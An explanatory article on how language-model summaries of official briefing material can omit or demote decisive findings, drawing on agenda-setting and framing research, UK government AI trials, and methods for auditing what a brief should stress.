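# How AI-written summaries change what official briefings emphasise, and how to check them

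## What a briefing document is and how a language model writes one

A briefing document, or brief, is a short text that lets someone decide or speak without reading the material behind it. That material, called the source, may be a report, a scientific study, the transcript of a hearing or a pile of submissions from the public. Civil servants, committee staff and caseworkers used to write all their briefs themselves. Many now have the first draft written by a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting it a word at a time. A common worry is that these programs invent facts, but a brief can also mislead even if every sentence in it is true, by omitting or playing down something its reader needed.

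In an invented example, a legislative committee spends two days on a plan to replace flood sirens with mobile phone alerts, and its staff publish a 140-page hearing report. The minister's office asks a language model to summarise the report in one page. The minister reads in the summary that the alerts reached 96% of phones in trials, that they would cost a third less than the sirens, that most witnesses backed the change, and that several raised technical questions about implementation. All four statements are true. One of the technical questions, on page 97 of the report, came from an engineer at the network operator, who testified that the phone masts in two valleys lose power in the same storms that flood the valleys. The minister approves the removal of the sirens without learning about this problem.

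### What briefs are for

In a British ministry, the usual briefing document is the submission, a few pages setting out options for a minister to choose between. A legislator gets a note before a hearing, with questions to put to the witnesses. A caseworker may get a one-page summary of a file hundreds of pages long. The writer is usually junior to the reader but knows the source far better, and briefing depends on that difference in knowledge.

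Few readers of a brief have time to open the source, and some lack the training to follow a technical study. Omissions are also harder to check than errors, because nothing in the brief shows that something is missing. A reader can check a doubtful sentence by looking it up in the source, but to find what was left out they have to go through the whole source, which the brief was meant to save them from doing.

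James March and Herbert Simon named the underlying process "uncertainty absorption" in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Someone close to the evidence draws a conclusion and passes it on without the evidence. The next person up can judge the conclusion only by how much they trust whoever drew it, and after three or four such steps a very uncertain guess can look like a settled fact. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann later devoted a chapter of *Organization and Decision* to the idea. Organisations need some uncertainty absorption, because they would never act if everybody re-examined all the evidence, but it becomes a problem when the omitted evidence would have changed the decision.

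One well-documented case involves no AI. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing the crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how the engineers' concern weakened as it passed up to managers. The Board wrote that the higher information travels in a hierarchy, the more it gets "'rolled-up,' abbreviated, and simplified". Engineers had already shortened their damage assessment to a 40-minute presentation to fit the schedule, and it was down to a three-minute item by the time it reached the managers in charge of the mission.

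The Board also reprinted one slide from the longer briefing, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in the presentation of information. The slide's title began "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism", which sounds like reassurance about the damage, but Tufte pointed out that it referred to the choice of test models. Below it were eleven short sentences on six levels of hierarchy. The last line listed the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests behind the damage model. That made the foam 640 times as large, a ratio that later analysis revised to 400. The Board found many causes for the accident, and nobody can show that a better slide would have saved the crew. The slide still shows how much a misleading title and a place at the bottom can obscure a decisive figure.

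At NASA, somebody near the bottom of this chain knew the tests and could have answered a question about them. When a model condenses a report that nobody in the office has opened, there may be nobody to ask about it.

### How the text comes about

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose internal settings its developers have fitted to enormous amounts of text. Given a passage, it returns a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To get a summary, the user places the source in the model's input together with an instruction, such as a request for 300 words for a minister. The model computes probabilities for the first word of the answer, and the software picks one, usually from among the likeliest. That word joins the input, the model computes probabilities for the second word, and so on until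 it produces an end marker or hits a cap on length. If $x$ stands for the source and the instruction, and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the words of the summary, then

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A language model can write a summary without first listing the source's findings, let alone ranking them. A careful human summariser might mark up the report, choose five points and put them in order before writing. A model's training gives it a good approximation of what summaries tend to contain, and its internal calculations may well track something like importance, but there is no written ranking for anyone to check and dispute.

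The length limit still forces the model to choose which findings to include. Three hundred words hold perhaps ten findings, so each sentence given to one leaves less room for the others. Early words also influence later ones, because the probability of each word depends on all the text before it. Opening with cost savings, for example, tends to make further text about costs more likely. Many recent models write working notes before they answer, and any user can ask for a ranked list of findings first. Someone can then check that ranking, though it may not match what the minister would have wanted.

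All this assumes a single pass, in which the whole source fits into the model's input. Current models can take in whole books, but thousands of submissions may still be too much, and older or cheaper models run out of room sooner. The alternative is hierarchical summarisation, in which the model summarises each part of the source separately and then combines the partial summaries. Suppose that software splits a 90,000-word transcript into 30 parts of 3,000 words. The model reduces each part to 150 words, which makes 4,500 in all, and then reduces those to 450. A finding now has to be kept at both steps to appear in the final summary. If each step keeps a certain kind of finding 70% of the time, independently of the other, the final summary includes it 49% of the time. The second step works without the transcript, so it cannot restore what the first step dropped.

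The hierarchical method is most likely to lose points that are scattered through a document. If twelve witnesses each mention the same problem briefly, the summary of each part may leave it out, even though it is the most common complaint in the transcript. A single pass at least has all twelve mentions in its input. However, the hierarchical method guarantees every part of a long document some space in the first round of summaries, which a single pass does not.

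Working systems may also select passages before any writing starts. Redbox, whose design is public, is one example. The UK's Department for Business and Trade adapted it for its own staff from code by I.AI, a government AI team. The department's *DBT: Redbox* (2025) describes how the system worked early that year. Software cut each uploaded document into chunks and turned each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a user made a request, the software retrieved the chunks that were similar enough to it, using a threshold of 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model since superseded, then wrote the answer.

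This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, works better for specific questions, such as one about leave policy, than for summaries. A request to summarise a report doesn't resemble any particular finding, and a passage's similarity to the request doesn't show how important it is. The department listed summarisation among the tasks that use retrieved chunks along with the user's original input. To the extent that a summary depends on those chunks, it will leave out any passage below the threshold, however important.

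### Salience, demotion, faithfulness and coverage

Salience is how prominent a finding is in a text, judged by whether it appears, where it appears, how much space it gets and how it is worded. Demotion means that a finding is less salient in the brief than in the source. The flood hearing can illustrate each way a brief may shift emphasis.

| Change | In the hearing report | In the brief |
|---|---|---|
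| Omission | Masts in two valleys lose power in the storms that flood them | Nothing about masts |
| Later placement | The first point in the engineer's testimony | The last line, after the contract dates |
| Weaker wording | The masts "lose power" | The masts "may see some disruption" |
| Firmer wording | Alerts reached 96% of phones in dry-weather trials | Alerts reach 96% of phones |
| Changed framing | Whether people in the valleys will get a warning | What backup batteries would cost |

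A finding placed later often gets less space, which also demotes it. Firmer wording emphasises the finding itself and plays down the caveat, here the dry weather, so uncertainty absorption takes place within a single sentence. Changed framing can favour one interpretation even when every finding keeps its position and full length. Whether such shifts influence readers is a long-standing question in agenda-setting research, the study of how prominent coverage affects what people consider important.

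Anyone who cuts 140 pages to one has to demote nearly everything, and a brief that kept the proportions of its source would often serve the reader badly. Demotion becomes a fault when the reader needed the demoted finding for the decision at hand.

Two measures of quality help to keep this apart from ordinary error. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports. Coverage is the share of the source's findings that appear in the summary, counted equally or weighted by importance. Shrink the hearing report to three sentences:

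> Alerts reached 96% of phones in trials. They would cost a third less than the sirens. The masts in two valleys lose power in the storms that flood the valleys.

A brief with only the first two sentences scores two out of two for faithfulness and two out of three for coverage. Coverage would be lower still if the findings were weighted by importance, since the missing sentence is the one most likely to change the minister's mind. The scores differ because faithfulness is measured over the statements in the brief and coverage over the findings in the source. Someone can therefore check every line of the brief correctly without learning about the masts.

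Faithfulness is hard to check. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which language-model systems sorted claims about policy research reports into six categories of truthfulness, separating, for instance, partly inaccurate claims from unsupported ones. The systems were right 48 to 54 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score about 17 per cent, but a department could hardly rely on these systems to vet a brief. They were baseline configurations, and stronger models may do much better. The test also involved judging claims rather than writing summaries, and it did not measure coverage.

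### Official use in 2025 and 2026

Several British departments have published accounts of how they use these tools. The Department for Business and Trade's trial of Redbox had about 200 users in February 2025, around 50 of them active on a given day. Redbox's intended uses included condensing long policy documents, reports and briefings, and the department acknowledged that its outputs "may influence and shape the decision-making process". The department made users responsible for verifying the answers and had the tool supply citations to help them. Citations help users check whether a sentence in the summary is faithful to its source, but they don't help users notice a finding that the summary omits.

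I.AI closed its own Redbox in December 2025, but the trade ministry kept its version and rebuilt it around particular tasks. The Department for Business and Trade's *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (2026) describes a Submissions Checker, which tests the clarity of a draft's argument and evidence, and which one policy adviser called "an independent pair of eyes". A model can therefore both condense the sources and check the resulting paper. If the checker has only the draft to work on, it may well catch a weak argument but cannot detect a finding that was lost before drafting began. A merged department replaced the ministry in July 2026. In September it released the evaluation of the original trial, the Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), eighteen months after the trial ended.

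Other staff use Microsoft's Copilot, a general assistant built into office software. The Department for Work and Pensions gave it to 3,549 people in central office roles between October 2024 and March 2025. In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 Trial*, the department set out to measure time saved, job satisfaction and quality of work. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot trial*, summarising documents, searching for information and writing emails were among the tasks that saved staff the most time, and 73% said their work was better.

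The Department for Business and Trade also ran a Copilot trial. Its *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025) gives a satisfaction rate of 72% among respondents to a diary study and lists summarising research among the tasks that took less time. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reported that participants also noticed invented content in the output. Omissions are harder to notice for someone who saved time by not reading the full report, so these satisfaction rates are weak evidence of how well the summaries cover their sources.

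Caseworkers and consultation teams also use AI summaries. The Home Office has tried out summaries of asylum interviews, and Canada's government has used models to summarise the replies to a national consultation. In defence, the practice goes back at least to October 2024, when the armed forces minister Luke Pollard disclosed that AI was helping to analyse over 8,000 responses to the Strategic Defence Review, totalling some 2.2 million words (Army Technology, *UK MoD using AI to help prepare Defence Review outcome*). The review's secretariat refused to name the program, according to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported from a freedom of information request that the ministry keeps no central record of where AI has contributed to its policy papers and leaves individual staff to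 verify what the tools produce.

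## How the emphasis of a summary affects what readers think and decide

How closely a brief needs checking depends partly on how strongly its emphasis influences its readers. If ministers weighed every finding on its merits, whatever its position and wording, giving a finding less emphasis would do little harm as long as the brief still included it. Researchers first studied this influence in newspapers and television, decades before language models could write summaries.

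### Agenda-setting

The founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), compared the concerns of 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, with the news they were getting during the 1968 American presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw drew names at random from the electoral rolls of five precincts and kept only people who had not firmly decided how to vote, since these seemed most open to influence. Interviewers asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, the researchers sorted the political coverage of nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes into 15 categories and separated major items from minor ones by position and length. On television, a major item ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the first three stories.

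The coverage correlated almost perfectly with the voters' answers, at 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the paper's tables list only five main issues, and a correlation across so few points is imprecise. The figures also combine all the voters and all the outlets. Correlations for individual outlets ranged from 0.30 for major items in *Time* and *Newsweek* to 0.96 for major items in the *New York Times*.

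McCombs and Shaw conceded that a correlation could not prove coverage had shaped opinion. Editors may cover what their readers already care about, or editors and readers may both be reacting to the same events. They thought the second explanation implausible, because voters had few ways to follow national politics except through the media.

Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch recordings of the evening news on four consecutive days. Without telling the viewers, the researchers had cut some stories and added others from an archive. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories, 18 minutes in all, about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second place among eight national problems in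 the first group and did not change rank in the second.

In a second experiment, three groups of 14 or 15 people each watched regular stories on one problem (pollution, defence or inflation) and none on the other two. Pollution rose from fifth to second in importance among people who saw the pollution stories, and defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw the defence stories. The inflation stories had no such effect, but viewers had already rated the importance of inflation at 18.5 out of 20, which left little room for it to rise. The groups were small, and the researchers randomised whole viewing sessions instead of individuals. However, viewers filled in the final questionnaire a day after the last broadcast, so the effect lasted at least that long.

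The stories also affected how people judged the president, an effect the researchers called priming. In the second experiment, the correlation between viewers' ratings of Jimmy Carter on defence and their ratings of his overall performance was 0.88 among those who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among those who had not. The pattern was less regular for ratings of Carter's competence, and in the first experiment it was reversed. If priming works for briefs too, a minister who reads a page mostly about costs will tend to judge the whole plan by its costs.

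Agenda-setting theory first described how people come to see a topic, such as flood warnings, as important. McCombs and others later added a second level, which describes how people come to associate a topic with certain attributes, such as thinking of phone alerts mainly as cheap or mainly as fragile. Researchers disagree about whether this differs from framing. The second level matters more for briefs, because a topic is already on the agenda by the time a minister opens a brief about it.

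### From the evening news to one brief

A minister reading a one-page summary depends on second-hand information, as the Chapel Hill voters did. The position and length that made a news item "major" also make a point prominent in a brief. The minister is worse off in one respect, because the brief may be the only account of the hearing they ever see. The voters had nine outlets between them, so an issue that one editor ignored could still turn up elsewhere.

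The comparison is weak in other respects. The New Haven viewers saw stories on the same problem day after day, whereas a minister may spend five minutes on a brief. People mostly come across news while doing something else, but a minister reads in order to decide and may be looking for hidden problems. The Chapel Hill figures also describe voters as a group, and a group's priorities can closely match those in the news even though many of its members' priorities do not.

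In the New Haven experiments, viewers ranked a problem higher after seeing stories about it, but four days without any such stories did not make them rank it lower. They had known about defence and pollution for years and went on caring about them. A minister who already knows that phone masts can lose power in a storm might likewise think of it even if the brief omits it, but one who has never heard of the problem has no earlier concern to draw on.

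Iyengar and colleagues also looked into why some viewers were more affected than others. The more objections people listed to the stories, the less their sense of a problem's importance rose, with a correlation of −0.40. Viewers who remembered more of the stories were no more affected than the rest. The people who objected were mostly those who knew a lot about politics. An experienced official might therefore resist a slanted brief better than an ordinary reader, if that experience covers the subject, though it is hard to argue against an omission.

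### Framing experiments on officials and politicians

Several teams have tested officials using a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised in 1981. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) included a version of it in a survey of 2,878 staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. In this version, a new disease is expected to infect 12,000 people, and the health authorities must choose between two treatments. One group of staff read that Treatment 1 would save 4,000 people, while Treatment 2 offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. The other group read that 8,000 people would die under Treatment 1, while Treatment 2 offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 12,000 would.

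The researchers intended the two versions to describe the same choice. The gamble saves 4,000 people on average in both, since

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 12{,}000 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 = 4{,}000.$$

Yet 22% of the staff chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 65% when they read about deaths. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for age, seniority, subject of degree and whether the person worked on health. (That does not show that health specialists were as easily swayed as everyone else, which would have needed a separate comparison.)

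The first version leaves unstated what happens to the people the treatment fails to save. Banuri and colleagues argued that this ambiguity should make the gamble more attractive and so narrow the gap. But it could also widen the gap, because someone who takes "4,000 people will be saved" to mean at least 4,000 has a sensible reason to prefer the sure option. Part of the gap would then come from a real difference in meaning.

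Elected politicians respond in much the same way. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They found the politicians at least as prone as other people to several common anomalies of choice, and framing strongly affected their attitude to risk. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* reported a Loewen-led team's figures for 154 members of parliament. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, by Sheffer and Loewen, found that the two wordings also changed the risk preferences of 440 local politicians in the United States.

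| Group | Chose the gamble, lives saved | Chose the gamble, deaths | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the 1981 experiment, as given by Banuri and colleagues | 28% | 78% | 50 |
| World Bank and British aid staff (Banuri and colleagues) | 22% | 65% | 43 |
| Belgian MPs (Pacific Standard) | 40% | 82% | 42 |
| Canadian MPs (Pacific Standard) | 34% | 79% | 45 |
| Israeli MPs (Pacific Standard) | 53% | 68% | 15 |

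The 154 MPs were split across three countries and two wordings, so each percentage is based on roughly 25 people, and the small Israeli gap may be chance. The problem is also an extreme case, because it is only a few lines about an imaginary disease, and the respondent has no file to consult and faces no consequences. Real briefs usually contain more, and a careful writer might give both figures. Still, writers constantly have to choose between wordings like these. "Alerts reached 96% of phones" and "one phone in 25 received no alert" describe the same result, and a faithfulness check would pass either.

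Banuri and colleagues also found that officials can misread even a fully reported result if it conflicts with their views. They showed staff a table from an invented study. For some staff, it described a trial of a skin cream, in which 223 of 298 users got better (75%), against 107 of 128 non-users (84%). Non-users did better, but anyone who compares only 223 with 107 will conclude that the cream works. For other staff, the same four numbers described the effect of a minimum wage on the incomes of the poor. 65% of staff interpreted the numbers correctly when they were about the cream, but only 45% did when they were about the minimum wage. People who wanted more equal incomes were less likely to get the answer right when it counted against a minimum wage, and people who accepted inequality were less likely to get it right when it counted in favour.

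### Experiments with AI summaries

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on 2,004 American adults. It was preregistered, meaning that they published their main hypotheses beforehand. Each participant saw a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. A control group of 396 saw only the results. Four other groups of about 400 each also saw a 100-word summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the summary from the same results, under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

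The summaries added no facts to the page, so any effect came from repetition and emphasis. Afterwards, participants rated their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and their support for a related policy, each on a six-point scale. The table gives the average shift compared with the control group, and a plus sign means a shift towards the favourable view. Cohen's $d$, in brackets, is the shift divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary.

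| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intention | +0.15 (0.09), not significant | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (0.04), not significant | −0.34 (−0.23) |

A $d$ of 0.25 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of a benefits summary had a more favourable attitude than about 60% of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. The paper's abstract reports shifts in all three outcomes, but intentions and policy support moved reliably only after a summary of harms. The difference in strength between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance, so these results do not establish that summaries of harms are more persuasive than summaries of benefits.

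For briefs, comparing the two summaries with each other is more useful than comparing them with the control group, because an official who gets a brief will read one summary or another. Both kinds of summary condensed the same twelve results, but their readers ended up 0.77 points apart in attitude (about half a standard deviation) and 0.40 points apart in policy support.

The summary's position had weaker effects. A summary at the top of the page influenced attitudes more than one in the middle, but the difference was clear only for summaries of harms ($d$ = 0.17). Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who were unfamiliar with the topic or trusted AI more. Familiarity mattered less for summaries of harms. The researchers asked about familiarity after people had read the page, so reading it may have affected their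 answers.

These summaries were deliberately one-sided, unlike most briefs. Other researchers have measured how far models change a source's framing without being instructed to. The participants were also doing a paid task, typically in under five minutes, on a static page whose links did not work.

In the second experiment, people had to read the underlying material. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products (a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags) that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy. Participants first read the seller's description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, and the others saw the reviews first. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales. The researchers edited Amazon's own summaries by hand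 to make a favourable and an unfavourable version, so a summary sometimes contradicted the accompanying reviews.

On average the summary moved attitudes by 0.64 points in its own direction and purchase intentions by 0.61. The averages hide large differences. For someone with a typical earlier rating, the published model of the attitude scores gives

$$\text{shift} = 0.387 - 0.232\,V + 0.503\,F - 0.362\,V F,$$

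where $V$ is 1 for a favourable summary and −1 for an unfavourable one, and $F$ is 1 if the summary came before the reviews and 0 if it came after. An unfavourable summary that people read first moved them by about 1.5 points, over a third of the distance between the ends of the scale. A favourable one that they read after the reviews moved them by less than 0.2.

The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the two sources conflicted, the reviews changed people's attitude ratings in about 78% of cases and the summaries in about 54%, so readers who read the underlying material could correct much of the impression the summary had given.

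Participants were less good at noticing that a summary had influenced them. Asked which sources had been most helpful, they ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, although by the researchers' measure it had influenced them more than the reviews in 27 to 28%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result is exploratory. A person might also find a summary unhelpful and know that it had put them off, so the helpfulness rankings may not show whether people noticed its influence. In addition, the researchers measured influence as the change right after each source appeared, so when the sources agreed, most of the change could be attributed to the first. The result is still a reason to be wary when officials say that a summary merely gave them the gist.

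### Whether officials would react like shoppers and searchers

None of these experiments tested how officials decide after reading a model-written brief, so applying the results to government is an inference. The Home Office's asylum pilot found no effect on decision quality, which is a reason for caution. Unlike online shoppers and searchers, officials have expertise, colleagues and sometimes the source itself.

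Expertise helps people resist some kinds of slant. The knowledgeable viewers in New Haven argued back, and people familiar with a health topic were harder to persuade of its benefits. But the aid staff and politicians, who prepare or make policy, still responded to the wording of the disease problem. This is probably because knowing a subject helps people dispute a claim, and describing the same outcome as lives saved or as deaths makes no false claim to dispute. Ministers also move between departments and often decide on subjects that are new to them, where they may respond more like the shoppers than the specialists.

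There is one small piece of evidence on whether talking to colleagues helps. Banuri and colleagues repeated their questions with 81 staff at a retreat for the British department's economists, first individually and then, for those who stayed, in 39 pairs who talked before answering. Discussion did not reduce the effect of framing. Accuracy on the table of results rose by 12%, though some of that may have come from seeing the question twice. The researchers suggested that the table has a right answer which people recognise once somebody points it out, while the disease problem has none. By that reasoning, a colleague could correct the minister's misreading of a percentage. A colleague who knew about the masts could also supply the missing finding, since nobody needs persuading that masts without power send no alerts.

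Access to the source seems to help only if people read it. In the study by Xu and colleagues, participants had all twelve search results on the same page as the summary, and the summary still influenced them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants had to rate the product again after seeing the reviews, and the reviews could undo the summary's effect. An official whose brief links to a 140-page report is probably closer to the situation of Xu's participants. For an official with time to read only two or three passages of the source, the shopping experiment suggests reading them before the brief.

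Higher stakes might make officials more careful than survey participants paid a few dollars, but they might make no difference to an official with forty briefs to read that evening.

### How much checking a brief deserves

Suppose, for illustration, that a slanted brief shifts officials' views by the same quarter of a standard deviation as in the search experiment, and that officials approve a plan when their view of it passes some threshold. If the case is evenly balanced, so that half of officials would approve it, a slant in its favour raises the share to about 60%, which changes one decision in ten. A slant against the plan would lower the share from 90% to about 85%, or from 99% to about 98%. Checking order, wording and framing therefore matters most when the decision is close. It is also important when an office takes many similar decisions from summaries with the same slant. A caseworking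 unit with 10,000 evenly balanced cases a year would decide about 1,000 of them differently, though no single file would look wrong.

This calculation doesn't cover omissions. The participants in the search experiment had every fact in front of them, so the shifts measure only the effect of emphasis on people who could have read the rest. A missing finding may make no difference, or it may reverse the decision of almost anyone who learns of it. Deciding how much to check by how close the decision looks is therefore risky, because the official usually judges closeness from the brief itself. The four points in the minister's summary left out the masts, which made replacing the sirens look like a plan that nine in ten ministers would approve.

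## Deciding beforehand what the brief should stress

The minister's staff could defend leaving the problem with the phone masts out of their one-page summary of the flood hearing, because only one engineer raised it, on page 97 of 140, and one page has no room for every objection. Rereading the brief can't settle that argument, and neither can reading the full hearing report unless people already agree on what mattered in it. An auditor therefore needs a reference list that ranks the source's findings by importance and is fixed before anyone reads the brief.

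The timing matters because a brief influences the people who check it, just as the summaries in the shopping experiment had more effect on people who read them first. A checker who starts with the brief will tend to list the findings it contains, and will then conclude that nothing is missing.

A reference list of the points a brief should stress can draw on the source's own emphasis, summaries by several people, the questions behind the decision, or the law. These can produce quite different lists for the same document, so a brief may pass when checked against one list and fail against another.

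### The source's own emphasis

Most reports already contain a rough ranking. The executive summary names only some findings, the recommendations come in an order, and some topics get a chapter while others get a footnote. A checker can turn this ranking into a list fairly quickly, without knowing much about the subject, and a second checker should produce nearly the same list. Using this list also holds the brief to the judgement of the people who know the evidence best.

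But those people wrote for their own purposes, and sometimes their emphasis is the problem. The Columbia slide had a reassuring title and gave the volume of the foam on its last line. A brief that copied the slide's emphasis would have passed this check. A transcript hardly ranks its contents, since the space a topic gets depends on who talked longest. The masts take up perhaps a page of the flood report, so they would come near the bottom of the list.

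Checking a brief against the report's executive summary can also be circular. If the model had that summary in its input, it may have relied heavily on it, and the checker learns little except that the model copied it well.

### Agreement among human summaries

The pyramid method bases emphasis on the combined choices of several readers instead of one author's. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced it in 2004 to score computer-written summaries, and *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) explains it in detail. Several people separately summarise the same source. An annotator then breaks their summaries into units of meaning no longer than a clause, much like atomic claims (statements cut down to a single fact), and weights each unit by the number of summaries that contain it.

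In one of their examples, six people summarised news stories about a case of industrial espionage. All six wrote that the executive José Ignacio López had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of six. Only three said he moved in March 1993, so the date has a weight of three. Usually a few units appear in every summary and a great many appear in just one, and the method is named after this shape.

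Suppose that four officials each summarise the flood hearing:

| Finding | Weight (summaries that contain it) |
|---|---|
| Alerts reached 96% of phones in trials | 4 |
| Alerts would cost a third less than the sirens | 4 |
| Most witnesses backed the change | 3 |
| The masts in two valleys lose power in the storms that flood the valleys | 2 |
| The trials took place in dry weather | 2 |
| Several witnesses raised technical questions | 1 |

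The score compares a brief with the best possible brief of the same size:

$$P = \frac{\text{total weight of the findings in the brief}}{\text{highest total weight that the same number of findings could have}}$$

The minister's brief contained four of these findings, with a total weight of 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 12. The four with the highest weights add up to 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13, so the brief scores 12/13, or 0.92.

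This version of the score does not penalise a brief for including too few findings. A brief containing only the 96% and the cost saving scores a perfect 8/8, because no other pair of findings weighs more. Nenkova and colleagues also define a version that compares every brief with the best possible brief of average human length, measured in findings. The four officials included 16 findings in total, an average of four each, so the brief with two findings scores 8/13, or 0.62. In a 2005 evaluation of summarising programs, this second version separated good systems from bad ones more clearly and agreed more closely with other human judgements. It is also the version to use when looking for omissions.

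People choose different content when they summarise the same text, and the same person may choose differently on another day. The pyramid method is valuable because it allows for such honest disagreement, so several different briefs can earn full marks. Here the fourth place could go to the masts or to the dry weather.

But a score of 0.92 is far too high for a brief that left out the masts. The weight measures how many writers mentioned a finding, not how much harm would follow if the minister never heard of it. The method also assumes that all the writers are equally good. An engineer who knew phone networks would have put the masts first, while three generalists might have skipped that page. An office that uses the method should pick writers who together know the subject, and should look into any finding that only one of them included before dismissing it as minor.

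Having four people read 140 pages also took far more time than the model saved. The method makes most sense for a sample of briefs, or for a document that many offices will summarise.

### Questions the decision-maker needs answered

An auditor can also start from the decision. Before approving the removal of the sirens, the minister needs to know whether people in the valleys will get a warning during a flood, what happens if the alerts fail, and whether the sirens could be brought back later. The auditor looks for answers in the source and ranks them by how much each could change the decision. The masts come first in this ranking, and the brief can leave out twenty pages on siren maintenance contracts without the auditor counting that as a demotion.

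This is the only one of the four approaches that ranks findings by their consequences, and for most briefs it should supply the top of the list. Its weakness is that people have to know what to ask. A minister who has never heard that phone masts fail in storms will not ask about power supplies. General questions help, such as in what conditions the trial succeeded, what would make the plan fail, and which of the witnesses who disagreed knew most about the subject. An office that favours a plan may also draw up questions that are easy to answer in the plan's favour, so somebody outside the team should be able to add some.

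### Matters the law requires

Some findings belong on the list whatever anyone thinks of them, because a statute obliges the decision-maker to consider them and omitting one can invalidate the decision. The High Court of Australia decided such a case in 1986, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend*. A mining company had written to the government to correct an official report that, it argued, understated what it stood to lose from an Aboriginal land claim. The department's brief did not mention the correspondence, and the minister decided to grant the land. The court held that the minister had failed to consider something the law required, even though the minister had relied on the department's summary.

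Legal requirements are easy to list. They stay the same from one source to the next, so a department can write a template for each type of decision before any report arrives. They also leave an office little room to tailor the list to the outcome it wants.

However, the law usually specifies topics rather than findings. A statute may require a minister to consider the effects on disabled people, but a brief can include a line about disabled people without mentioning that deaf residents rely on the sirens' flashing lights. Many decisive facts are also not legally required. A legal list is a minimum, and the decision questions add most of the substance.

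For an ordinary brief, a reasonable procedure is to list the legal matters and the decision questions, find the answers in the source, and then read the executive summary for anything important the questions missed. If one method ranks a finding high and another ranks it low, recording the disagreement is better than averaging the rankings.

### What language models treat as important

Drawing up a list by hand takes time, so an office may want to ask the model what it prioritised, or have a second model check the first. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer et al., 2025) tests how models select content and whether they can report their own priorities.

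Researchers asked 13 models to summarise the same documents in up to 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, assuming that a model short of space drops what it treats as least important. They checked what each summary kept by using questions that can be answered from most documents of a given type, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" GPT-4o proposed the questions, software grouped those with the same meaning, and the researchers merged overlapping groups by hand. A smaller model then answered each question from the full document and split the answer into atomic claims, and a checking program tested which claims the summary supported. The share of supported claims measures how well the summary answers the question, and a question that stays answerable in very short summaries counts as more salient.

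The documents were 200 abstracts of randomised medical trials, 185 literature reviews from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts, some of them from parliamentary committees. The transcripts averaged nearly 11,000 words and the other texts a few hundred. Eighteen experts rated the importance of the questions in their own field from 1 to 5, and the researchers asked the models to do the same.

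The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. The last column shows the average for a random baseline.

| Comparison | Models | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A model's summaries in one run and in another | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| A model's stated priorities and its summaries | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| A model's stated priorities and the experts' ratings | 0.32 | 0.06 |
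| A model's summaries and the experts' ratings | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Random selection reached 0.92, so the 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. Averaging over many documents probably smooths out most of the differences between runs. When the researchers compared runs claim by claim, agreement was about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's selections are therefore very consistent on average across many documents, but two drafts of the same brief can still differ in what they include.

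The 0.24 also needs context. On average, the models' choices matched the experts' ratings hardly better than random selection did. But the experts had only limited agreement with one another, from 0.16 in astrophysics to 0.60 for the meetings, and no summary can closely match the preferences of people who disagree.

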